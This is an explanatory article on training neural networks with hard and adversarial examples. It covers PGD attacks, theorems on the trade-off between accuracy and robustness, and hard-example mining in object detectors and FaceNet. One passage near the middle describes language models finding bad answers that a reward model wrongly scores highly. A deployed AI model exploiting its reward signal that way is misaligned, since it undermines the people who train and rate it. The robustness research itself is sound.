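# Training neural networks on hard and adversarial examples: effects on capability and robustness

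## What counts as a hard example and as adversarial training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights using many examples until the network does a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph. Ordinary training gives every example the same importance. An alternative is to concentrate on the examples the network currently gets wrong, and to find more of them by searching existing data, altering inputs slightly, or having people or other programs create new ones.

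People train networks on hard and adversarial examples to improve capability or robustness. Capability is how well a network does its task on ordinary inputs, which nobody chose to make it fail. Examples the network already gets right with confidence barely change its weights, so training on the ones it gets wrong seems like a better use of effort. Robustness is how well a network does when an adversary chooses the inputs, within stated limits. A spam filter, for example, needs robustness because people try to get past it. Training on failures has sometimes improved both, but in image classification, the best-studied case, networks trained to resist attack have usually done worse on ordinary images.

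### Average loss and worst-case loss

A hard example is a training example on which the current network has high loss or fails outright. An image that is hard early in training may therefore be easy later. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network with weights θ does on an input x with correct label y. Classifiers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

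Training lowers the loss by means of gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. A small step in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss. The training program takes one such step on a small random batch of examples, then another on the next batch, many thousands of times over. The goal that all these steps approximate is

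min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

where E stands for the average over examples as they ordinarily turn up.

A network with a low average error rate can still fail badly on inputs that are rare in ordinary use, and an adversary can look for those inputs. In the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, Kolter and Mądry (2018) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it misclassified about 1% of the test images. When they let a program change each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, the same network misclassified 71%. Inputs like these are called adversarial examples, which the American standards institute NIST (2025) describes as modified test samples that stay similar to the original but change the model's prediction. Here the term also covers any other input that someone made or chose in order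 to make a particular network fail.

If the worst case is what matters, then the worst case should go into the training goal. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it this way:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a change to the input and S is the set of changes the adversary may make. The inner max is an attack that finds, for each example, the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer min is training, which finds weights that keep even that loss low. Because the max is inside the min, the adversary moves second and can tailor its attack to the finished weights. The form is much older than deep learning, and Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

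The formula is attractive because success would provide a guarantee. If the inner loss is small for an example, no change in S fools the network on that example. The guarantee covers only changes in S, and deciding what S should be is most of the difficulty in applying the idea outside images.

### What the adversary may choose

The same min-max pattern applies to much more than altered pixels. An adversary picks something from a permitted set to raise the loss, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. The cases in the literature differ mainly in what the adversary picks.

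The mildest adversary can only reweight existing training examples, and the network minimises the weighted loss. An unrestricted adversary would put all the weight on the example with the highest loss, which in a large dataset is quite likely to be a mislabelled photograph. Practical methods of hard example mining (finding hard examples in existing data and training on them more than on the rest) therefore spread the weight over many examples. Even then, putting more weight on hard examples doesn't always help. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) scored the difficulty of images by how often a network misclassified them during training, and found that removing hard images could improve accuracy on unseen images.

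A stronger adversary can perturb an input within a perturbation budget ε, which for images usually means that no pixel may change by more than ε. The altered image keeps the label of the original. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy compared this to replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The copied label stays correct only while ε is small. Mądry and colleagues gave the example of an adversary that may move each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and can therefore turn any picture into a uniform grey square. No classifier could recover the original label from that square, and training on it would mean training on a false label.

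The least constrained adversary creates a new input instead of altering an existing one. A person writes a question, an opponent in a game steers towards an odd position, or another model composes a request. There is no ε and no label to copy, so someone has to supply the right answer and may get it wrong. Nobody computes the max; it is whatever the people or programs searching manage to find. The input need not look strange. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of 7,500 unmodified photographs of difficult scenes, such as objects in fog or partly hidden, which its makers collected adversarially. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) used it as a test set.

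From here on, adversarial training means training on adversarial examples that are regenerated as the network changes. A fixed collection of old failures is just more data, because the adversary can look for others once the network has fitted them. Goodfellow and colleagues regenerated their examples continually and described the procedure as "hard example mining among the set of noisy inputs", which seems to me the right way to see the connection between hard examples and adversarial training.

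 The noisy inputs are all the images within ε of a training image, and the attack picks out the ones with the highest loss.

### An attack worked by hand

A linear classifier shows why small changes to the input can have a large effect. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total, called the score, is above zero. Suppose there are five inputs with values between 0 and 1, the correct answer is "yes", and an adversary may change each input by up to ε = 0.15. The adversary lowers the score by subtracting 0.15 from each input with a positive weight and adding 0.15 to each input with a negative weight.

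| Input | Weight | Original value | Altered value | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.300 | 0.225 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.400 | −0.550 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.000 | 0.700 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.600 | −0.825 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.250 |
| Score | | | | 0.700 | −0.200 |

The answer flips to "no". The absolute weights sum to 6, so the score fell by 0.15 × 6 = 0.9. In general, this attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. No attack within the budget can lower it further, since each input can contribute at most ε times the absolute value of its weight.

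Only two of the 32 ways to move all five inputs up or down by 0.15 flip the answer, so a random change would rarely do it. The gap between random and adversarial changes widens with more inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if there are n inputs and the average absolute weight is m, the attack shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n while ε stays fixed. On MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, their linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, and the attack with ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%.

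They also tested random noise as training material. Networks trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, about the same as a network with no such training, so the benefit of adversarial training comes from how the perturbation is selected.

For a linear classifier, the inner maximization can be solved without a search. Adversarial training then amounts to ordinary training that subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the score in favour of the correct answer. Training can compensate by shrinking the weights or separating the classes more widely. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the subtraction worsens the fit if the classifier already underfits the data.

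### Projected gradient descent

A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but it does have a gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which does the same job locally. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε in the direction of that gradient's sign. This is exact for the linear classifier above. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short ones:

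1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If any pixel is now more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

The attack increases the loss; "descent" refers to the negative of the loss. For CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, and seven steps of size 2. The training program then uses the altered image and its original label to compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and updates the weights. On the next batch, it attacks the updated network. Each update requires seven extra gradient computations.

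Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the attack finds the exact maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the method still works, and apparently works better with stronger attacks. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the one-step attack at a large ε, the networks learned to handle those particular perturbations but had no robustness to PGD. The evidence that PGD comes close to the maximum is experimental. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This makes their conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would do much better plausible, but doesn't prove it.

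### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack must be stated because robust accuracy depends heavily on it. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At ε = 8, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it. Researchers now commonly use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, so that results are comparable. These tests usually give the attacker full knowledge of the network. NIST calls this assumption very strong but defends it as a way of testing against the worst case.

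Robustness to one kind of change also implies little about robustness to others. Kolter and Mądry warned that a network trained against one set of perturbations should not be expected to withstand a completely different set. They added that the set people care about, all the images that look reasonably the same to a human, is extremely hard to specify. Tasks other than image classification use different measures, such as win rate for a game-playing program, but the distinction between ordinary inputs and chosen ones still applies.

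Early results varied. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a large MNIST network on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial digits. Its error on clean digits fell from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%, and its error on adversarial digits was 17.9%, against 89.4% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. Kolter and Mądry also saw both errors fall on MNIST, but cautioned that the gain on clean digits was peculiar to that dataset. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained only on PGD examples gave every image the same label, so neither clean nor adversarial accuracy improved. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) could match 184 robust image classifiers to ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. The robust classifiers were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on clean images, depending on the dataset and the type of attack.

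Training on failures has variously improved both ordinary performance and robustness, improved one while worsening the other, and improved neither. The experiments differed in the adversary, the validity of the labels, the share of ordinary data in the mixture and the size of the network. When does training on failures improve ordinary performance, when does it improve robustness, and what does it take to improve both?

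## The argument that one network can be both accurate and robust

Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks have usually lost accuracy on clean inputs. This is either because no network can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, or because such networks exist but the usual training methods have not found them. Better training could produce such a network only in the second case.

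### Why the two goals might agree

If every input within ε of an ordinary input has one correct label, a classifier that always gives that label has zero error both on ordinary inputs and under attack. No error rate can be lower, so this classifier solves both the ordinary training problem and the min-max problem, with no tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Learning theorists call a problem realisable if the networks under consideration include such a classifier.

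Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, studied inputs that lie close to the decision boundary of the most accurate classifier. If no input lies within ε of that boundary, the most accurate classifier is also the best one under attack. If 2% of inputs lie within ε, the best classifier under attack has clean accuracy at most 2 points lower than the most accurate classifier.

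This guarantee depends on choosing an ε that suits the data. Chowdhury and Urner also constructed a problem with a clean gap between the classes in which a slightly excessive ε makes the most accurate classifier and the most robust one disagree on half of all inputs. If a classifier always gives the same answer, no attack can change its answer, so its robust accuracy is 50% when there are two equally common classes. That may be the best score available if ε is too large for the gap.

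The argument also depends on the classifier being perfect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, explains that in a space with many dimensions, a small set of errors can lie close to a large share of all inputs. Suppose that inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Two typical inputs are then about 78 apart in straight-line distance, but if a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error. A classifier can therefore be very accurate without being robust, even though the two goals coincide at zero error. Real images are not Gaussian, and they may have enough structure to escape this effect.

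People are the usual evidence that a nearly perfect classifier exists. Changing pixels by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 hardly alters how a picture looks, and people still name it correctly. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, questioned whether people are accurate enough to settle the matter. Networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use details that people ignore and that an adversary can alter. If so, human vision shows only that a classifier can be robust and fairly accurate. People may also have adversarial examples of their own, which would be harder to find because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's error with respect to the pixels.

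A more practical argument is that adversarial training should increase capability almost by definition, because once a network learns the right answer to an input that used to fool it, it no longer makes that error. Tsipras and colleagues discuss a popular version of this idea, in which adversarial training is the "ultimate" form of data augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples). The worst-case perturbation gives the most confusing copy, which should also be the most instructive.

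In their experiments this held for small training sets, especially on MNIST. With the full training sets, clean accuracy generally fell as ε grew. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, clean accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training and 79.6% with training on adversarial examples alone. Training on an equal mixture of ordinary and adversarial examples instead raised clean accuracy from 79.6% to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

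The argument's weakness is that correcting one error changes weights that also determine the answers to other inputs. Training can remove the errors that the adversary finds while leaving, or even creating, errors that it does not look for, and these go unseen. Some AI safety researchers therefore regard adversarial training mainly as a way to increase capability and do not trust it to make a system safe.

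### A proof for classes that lie far apart

The realisability argument assumes that a perfect classifier exists. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) showed that one exists if the classes are r-separated, meaning that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel, which is also the measure used for ε.

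The classifier in their theorem measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class, and answers with the closest class. The proof that it is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r is short:

1. Take an input x from class y. Its distance to class y is 0, and its distance to every other class is at least 2r.
2. Let an adversary move x by at most r. By the triangle inequality, its distance to each class changes by at most r.
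3. The altered input is therefore at most r from class y and at least r from every other class, so y is still the closest.

Yang and colleagues divide the distance from an input to each class by r and use the results as the classifier's scores. Each score then changes by at most 1/r per unit of movement, a property called local Lipschitzness. The correct score starts at least 2 away from the others, and a move of r changes each score by at most 1, so a tie is possible only if the adversary moves the full distance r and the classes are exactly 2r apart. They argue that training should aim for this kind of smoothness around the data.

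They then checked the condition on four image datasets. For each training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some of the classes in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.031 is about 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance divided by 2ε |
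|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The theorem requires the last column to be at least 1. Yang and colleagues left out a few SVHN and Restricted ImageNet images, including duplicates with different labels. On CIFAR-10, an adversary with the usual budget cannot move a training image closer than 0.181 to any training image of another class.

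Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these distances are between samples, whereas the theorem covers every image that could occur. They argue that close pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets, and that high accuracy and robustness should therefore be possible at least on those sets.

One of their own control experiments weakens this argument. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distances between classes were 0.125 among training images and 0.098 between test and training images. The comparison was meant to show that the true classes are farther apart, and they are, but the distances between the random classes still exceed 2ε = 0.062. No classifier could predict random labels for new images, even without an adversary, because there is no pattern to learn. Separation between samples therefore cannot by itself show that an accurate classifier exists,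 since any two photographs tend to differ a lot in at least one pixel.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, x₁, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

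With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier has to use the weak features to exceed 95% clean accuracy.

An adversary that can change each feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can move every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which shifts their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the other class, and their average has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature stays close to +1 or −1, so its sign does not change.

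The bound on robust accuracy follows from counting how often x₁ and the weak features conflict. In ordinary data the weak features always come from the distribution that belongs to the true label, so x₁ agrees with them with probability p. For any classifier, let a be the probability that it answers against both when they agree, and let c be the probability that it sides with x₁ when they conflict, averaged over the two labels. Then

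clean error = p·a + (1 − p)·c

Under the attack, the weak features come from the wrong label's distribution. With probability p, x₁ is right and conflicts with them, and the classifier is correct if it sides with x₁. With probability 1 − p, both are wrong, and the classifier is correct only if it answers against both. So

robust accuracy ≤ p·c + (1 − p)·a

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives p·c + p²/(1 − p)·a. Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, and this quantity is at least as large as the robust accuracy. If the clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, it follows that

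robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p)·δ

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, which a classifier reaches by using x₁ alone. The factor is 19 because x₁ and the weak features conflict on 5% of ordinary inputs and 95% of attacked ones, so each percentage point of clean accuracy gained by following the weak features lowers robust accuracy by 19 points.

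Adversarial training drops the weak features for the same reason as in the linear classifier worked by hand earlier. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the score on average, and the attack takes away ε. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, with a slightly larger η. Ordinary training gave more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave p on both. They saw similar behaviour in linear classifiers trained to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, where the adversarially trained one put no weight on pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold.

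If image classifiers rely on features like these, the network loses accuracy because it has stopped using information that predicts the label but that the adversary can control. In that case, the loss is not a defect of the training method.

### Whether real classes overlap

Yang and colleagues reply that this distribution is not r-separated. Its Gaussian features have unlimited range, so inputs with different labels can lie arbitrarily close together. They add that the bound requires ε to be at least 2η, whereas the usual ε is much smaller than the separation they measured. They therefore conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

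Both theorems are correct, so the dispute is over which of them describes photographs, and I don't think the measured distances can settle it.

If we drew 60,000 inputs from the example above, with its 10,000 weak features, it is almost certain that every pair would differ by more than 3 in at least one feature. That is fifty times the budget of 0.06, so the sample would easily pass Yang and colleagues' test. But no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on the distribution the sample came from.

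For photographs, human vision is better evidence. If a picture altered within the budget still plainly shows the same object, its label is still valid, and the classes as people understand them do not overlap at that budget. It is uncertain whether the last few points of a network's clean accuracy come from details that people do not use.

Accuracy and robustness can also be compatible when classes overlap. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) studied Gaussian classes, which always overlap. With two equally common classes, the most accurate classifier is also the most accurate under attack, but if one class is more common, no classifier is best both with and without attacks, whatever the training method, computing power or amount of data.

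When one class is more common than another, the most accurate classifier can differ from the most robust one, as an example with a single feature shows. Suppose 90% of inputs come from a class with mean +1 and 10% from a class with mean −1, both with standard deviation 1, and the adversary may move an input by 0.5. The most accurate classifier puts its boundary at −1.10, which gives a clean accuracy of 93.0% and a robust accuracy of 87.8%. The most robust classifier puts it at −2.20, which gives a clean accuracy of 91.1% and a robust accuracy of 90.1%. Under attack, inputs within 0.5 of the boundary count as errors, and most of those near −1.10 belong to the common class, so moving the boundary away from that class's mean improves robust accuracy. With three classes, Dobriban and colleagues found cases in which the best classifier under attack never predicts the middle class.

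Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, worked out how far apart the most accurate classifier and the best classifier under attack can be, for problems with two classes and classifiers that can draw any boundary. They compare the regions that the two classifiers assign to the same class. Their measure, geometric accuracy, is the Hausdorff distance between these regions within a bounded part of the space, which is the greatest distance from any point in either region to the nearest point in the other. This distance is not an error rate, because the effect on clean accuracy depends on how many inputs fall where the regions differ.

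They proved that this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary may have corners, and a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth. The single-feature example fits this pattern, as its boundary moves by 1.10 when ε is 0.5, by 0.12 when ε is 0.1 and by 0.011 when ε is 0.01.

Morris and colleagues contrast their theorem with earlier impossibility results for simple classifiers, and mention Nakkiran's proposal that robustness conflicts with simplicity rather than with accuracy. The proposal is consistent with the results of Mądry and colleagues, whose very small networks gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples. It does not account for the construction by Tsipras and colleagues, because the bound in that construction holds for every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers. The theorem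 and the construction don't contradict each other, because the theorem assumes continuous probability densities and the construction's strong feature x₁ takes only two values.

The new theorem also offers little practical assurance for images. Its constants depend on the data and can grow with the number of dimensions, and the version for finite data needs exponentially more examples as the dimensions increase. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, even the most favourable exponent in the proof gives a required number of examples with nearly 7,000 digits at ε = 0.031, ignoring constants.

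### Whether training can find such a network

Even if a robust classifier exists and enough examples would identify it, there may be no practical way to find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes a theorem about learning problems like this, in which an ordinary accurate classifier is easy to find but no statistical-query algorithm can find the robust one efficiently. These algorithms learn only from averages over the data, as gradient-based training largely does. Theorists built the problems to be hard, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs resembles them.

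The network may also need to be larger than ordinary accuracy requires. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a result of this kind for classifiers that fit noisy training data more closely than the noise should allow. If such a classifier has too few parameters, it cannot also be stable. Stability here is roughly how far inputs lie from the boundary at which the classifier's answer changes.

By 2023, some AI safety researchers spoke of a "robustness tax". They expected robust systems to be less capable than the best systems of their time, so the most capable systems would tend to remain easy to fool. Their evidence included the lower accuracy of robust image classifiers and the construction by Tsipras and colleagues. Bunzel's comparison of robust and ordinary networks suggests that robust image classifiers were still less accurate in 2026, but it cannot show that future methods will have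 the same drawback.

Others replied that, in some uses, poor robustness amounts to poor sample efficiency, meaning that the system needs more examples to learn the same thing. They were referring to language models trained with a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. The language model may find bad answers that the reward model scores highly. People then rate those answers, and the reward model learns from their ratings. It only has to be right about the answers the language model currently gives, so the only effect of its flaws may be extra rounds of rating.

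This reply assumes that people are not fooled themselves and can make enough corrections. The number needed may stay manageable if each correction fixes a whole family of errors. But if people have to correct most errors one by one, the number could grow exponentially, and nobody could collect the data.

The CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang and colleagues show how much accuracy and robustness depend on generalisation, meaning how well training carries over to new images. A network of standard design that had access to the test images during training reached a clean accuracy of 100.00% and a robust accuracy of 99.99% at ε = 0.031. The design was therefore large enough to be accurate and robust on those images, though the network may have memorised them. Without that access, a network of the same design, trained with the same loss, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 41.8% robust accuracy on the test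 images. On its training images, it reached 99.7% clean accuracy and about 85% robust accuracy.

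## Hard example mining in object detectors and large training sets

Researchers have used hard example mining longest in object detection, where the task is to draw a box around each object in a photograph and name it.

### Why detectors need mining

An object detector classifies many candidate regions of an image, each as a kind of object or as background. Almost all of them are background. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, put the imbalance at up to 100,000 background regions per object for detectors that slide a window across the whole image, and at around 70 to one for detectors that first narrow down the candidates. Most background is sky, grass and the like, which a network soon classifies with confidence. Each of these regions has a low loss, but their combined loss can exceed that of the few regions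 the network still gets wrong.

Hard example mining predates deep learning. In the mid-1990s, Sung and Poggio trained a face detector on all their face examples and a small random set of background regions, ran it on more images, added its false alarms to the training set and trained it again. Later researchers called this hard negative mining, where a "negative" is an example of background. The method suited models that train quickly, but a deep network needs hundreds of thousands of small updates, and freezing it periodically to search for false alarms would slow training badly.

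### Online hard example mining

Shrivastava and colleagues got round this by searching only the images already in the current batch. They modified a detector called Fast R-CNN, which receives about 2,000 candidate regions per image from a separate program. Fast R-CNN does most of its computation once per image, to produce a grid of features that all the regions share, so computing the loss of every region adds fairly little. Online hard example mining (OHEM) then works as follows:

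1. Take two images and compute the shared features of each.
2. Compute the current loss of every candidate region, about 4,000 in all.
3. Pick the region with the highest loss, and discard any lower-loss region that overlaps it heavily, since the two would count nearly the same error twice.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are 128 regions.
5. Compute the gradient from these 128 regions only, update the weights and move on to the next two images.

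Ordinary Fast R-CNN training samples 128 regions at random, subject to two rules of thumb. A quarter of the regions must contain objects, and the background regions must overlap an object slightly, on the guess that such regions are harder. Removing the first rule lowers accuracy by about 3 points. Online hard example mining (OHEM) instead selects the 128 regions with the highest loss. It needs neither rule, because if a class gets too little training, the loss on that class rises until its regions are selected.

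The usual score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP), a percentage averaged over object classes that is high when a detector finds most of the objects with few false alarms. On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with twenty classes, OHEM raised mAP from 67.2 to 69.9 on the 2007 test images and from 65.7 to 69.8 on the 2012 images. On COCO, a larger benchmark with a stricter score, OHEM raised mAP from 19.7 to 22.6. Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that the benefit grows with the size and difficulty of the training set, but their results on size are mixed. With extra training images, the gain grew from 2.7 to 4.6 points on VOC 2007 but shrank from 4.1 to 3.5 on VOC 2012.

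Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether training on far more regions could replace OHEM, since easy regions contribute little to the gradient and the hard ones might dominate without being selected. With 2,048 regions per batch and a retuned step size, the detector reached 68.7 on VOC 2007, 1.2 points below OHEM. OHEM also had the lowest average loss of all the methods over all candidate regions in the training images, including easy ones. In this case, training on the highest-loss regions therefore reduced the average loss fastest per update, although an update took 1.00 second with OHEM and 0.57 without.

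### Focal loss

One-stage detectors skip the narrowing-down and classify about 100,000 regions per image. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept all of these regions in training and changed the loss instead. If p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer for a region, the ordinary loss is −log p, and the focal loss is

FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

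The number γ controls how steeply the loss discounts easy examples. With γ = 0 this is the ordinary loss, and Lin and colleagues got the best results with γ = 2:

| Region | p | Ordinary loss | (1 − p)² | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.00105 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.81 | 1.865 |

Suppose an image has 1,000 such easy regions and one hard one. Under the ordinary loss, the easy regions' losses add up to 105, and the hard region accounts for 2% of the total loss. Under the focal loss, the easy regions' losses add up to 1.05, and the hard region accounts for 64% of the total.

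On COCO, one version of the detector scored 31.1 with γ = 0, 34.0 with γ = 2 and 32.2 with γ = 5, so focusing too much on the hard regions lowered the score. With a larger network, the focal loss reached 36.0, while the best of nine OHEM settings reached 32.8. Girshick co-wrote both papers, so a careless trial of OHEM is less likely. The main difference is that OHEM discards the easy regions, whereas the focal loss keeps them all at a small weight. For this detector, hard examples were more useful when the easy ones stayed in training.

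### An adversary that hides parts of objects

Hard example mining can only find examples that are already in the dataset. *A-Fast-RCNN* (Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta, 2017) argues that some occlusions and deformations of objects are so rare that even a large dataset will lack them. Wang and colleagues therefore trained two additional networks to produce such cases. These networks alter the detector's internal features for an object, because generating realistic pixels would be much harder.

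The occlusion network sets some cells of an object's feature grid to zero, as if something blocked that part of the object. It first learns from a search that blanks out one window of the grid at a time and records which window raises the detector's loss most. It then trains alongside the detector and learns from the masks that most reduce the detector's score for the right class. The deformation network splits the features into four groups and rotates each group by its own angle, up to 10 degrees in either direction.

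The 10-degree limit acts as a perturbation budget. Without it, the deformation network could turn objects upside down, which usually makes them hardest to recognise. The altered features keep the object's original label. In every batch of two images, one stays unaltered to prevent the detector from overfitting to altered objects.

Using both networks improved ordinary detection, raising mAP from 69.1 to 71.4 on VOC 2007 and from 66.4 to 69.0 on VOC 2012. Wang and colleagues note that this beats OHEM's 69.9 on VOC 2007 but falls short of its 69.8 on VOC 2012. However, they started from a better baseline than Shrivastava and colleagues did, and OHEM gained more over its own baseline on both benchmarks (2.7 points against 2.3 on VOC 2007, and 4.1 against 2.6 on VOC 2012). The two methods seem to find different errors, since combining one detector of each kind scored 71.7 on VOC 2012, more than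 combining two OHEM detectors (71.2) or two A-Fast-RCNN detectors (70.2).

A set of trials with a smaller detector separated the effect of occlusion from the effect of an adversary that adapts:

| Occlusion during training | mAP on VOC 2007 |
|---|---|
| None | 57.0 |
| Random cells | 57.3 |
| Occlusion network, frozen after its first training | 57.5 |
| Worst window found by search at each step | 57.7 |
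| Occlusion network, trained alongside the detector | 58.5 |

Gaps of a few tenths could be chance, but the last row stands out, which suggests that the adversary has to keep improving as the detector improves.

Accuracy rose here, although image classifiers trained on altered pixels usually lose some. A likely reason is that occluded and tilted objects occur in ordinary photographs, so the adversary was producing rare examples of the real task. When the adversary went beyond such examples, the detector made new errors. For instance, the adversary learned to hide the wheels of bicycles, which left features that no longer clearly matched the label "bicycle", and the detector then mistook a wheelchair for a bicycle.

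None of these three detector papers tested robustness. All the scores come from standard test images, without adversarial attacks, so it is unknown whether hard example mining or artificial occlusions made the detectors harder to deliberately fool.

### Where the hardest examples do harm

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, ran into trouble by choosing examples that were too hard. Their network turns a photograph of a face into a point in a 128-dimensional space, and the aim is for photographs of the same person to lie close together. Training uses triplets: an anchor photograph, a positive (the same person) and a negative (somebody else). If d(a, p) and d(a, n) are the squared distances from the anchor to the positive and to the negative, the loss is

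max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2)

and it reaches zero when the negative is farther away than the positive by at least 0.2. Most triplets satisfy this early on and contribute nothing to training, so the choice of triplets matters a lot. The obvious choice is the negative closest to the anchor. Schroff and colleagues found that early in training this could make the network collapse, meaning that it gave every face the same output.

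The formula suggests why training on the hardest negatives can make the network collapse. If the positive is at distance 0.5, a negative at 0.3 gives a loss of 0.4, one at 0.6 gives 0.1, and one at 0.8 gives zero. The loss is above 0.2 whenever the negative is closer than the positive. If the network maps all faces to one point, both distances are zero and every triplet has a loss of 0.2. Collapsing therefore lowers the loss on the hardest negatives, which are closer than the positive.

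Schroff and colleagues instead used what they called semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than 0.2. Triplets with these negatives have losses between 0 and 0.2, so collapse would increase their losses.

They also searched for the hardest faces within batches of about 1,800 rather than across the whole collection, where mislabelled and badly photographed faces would have dominated the result. For example, a second picture of the same person filed under another name lies very close to the anchor, so the search would pick it as a "hardest negative" even though its label is wrong.

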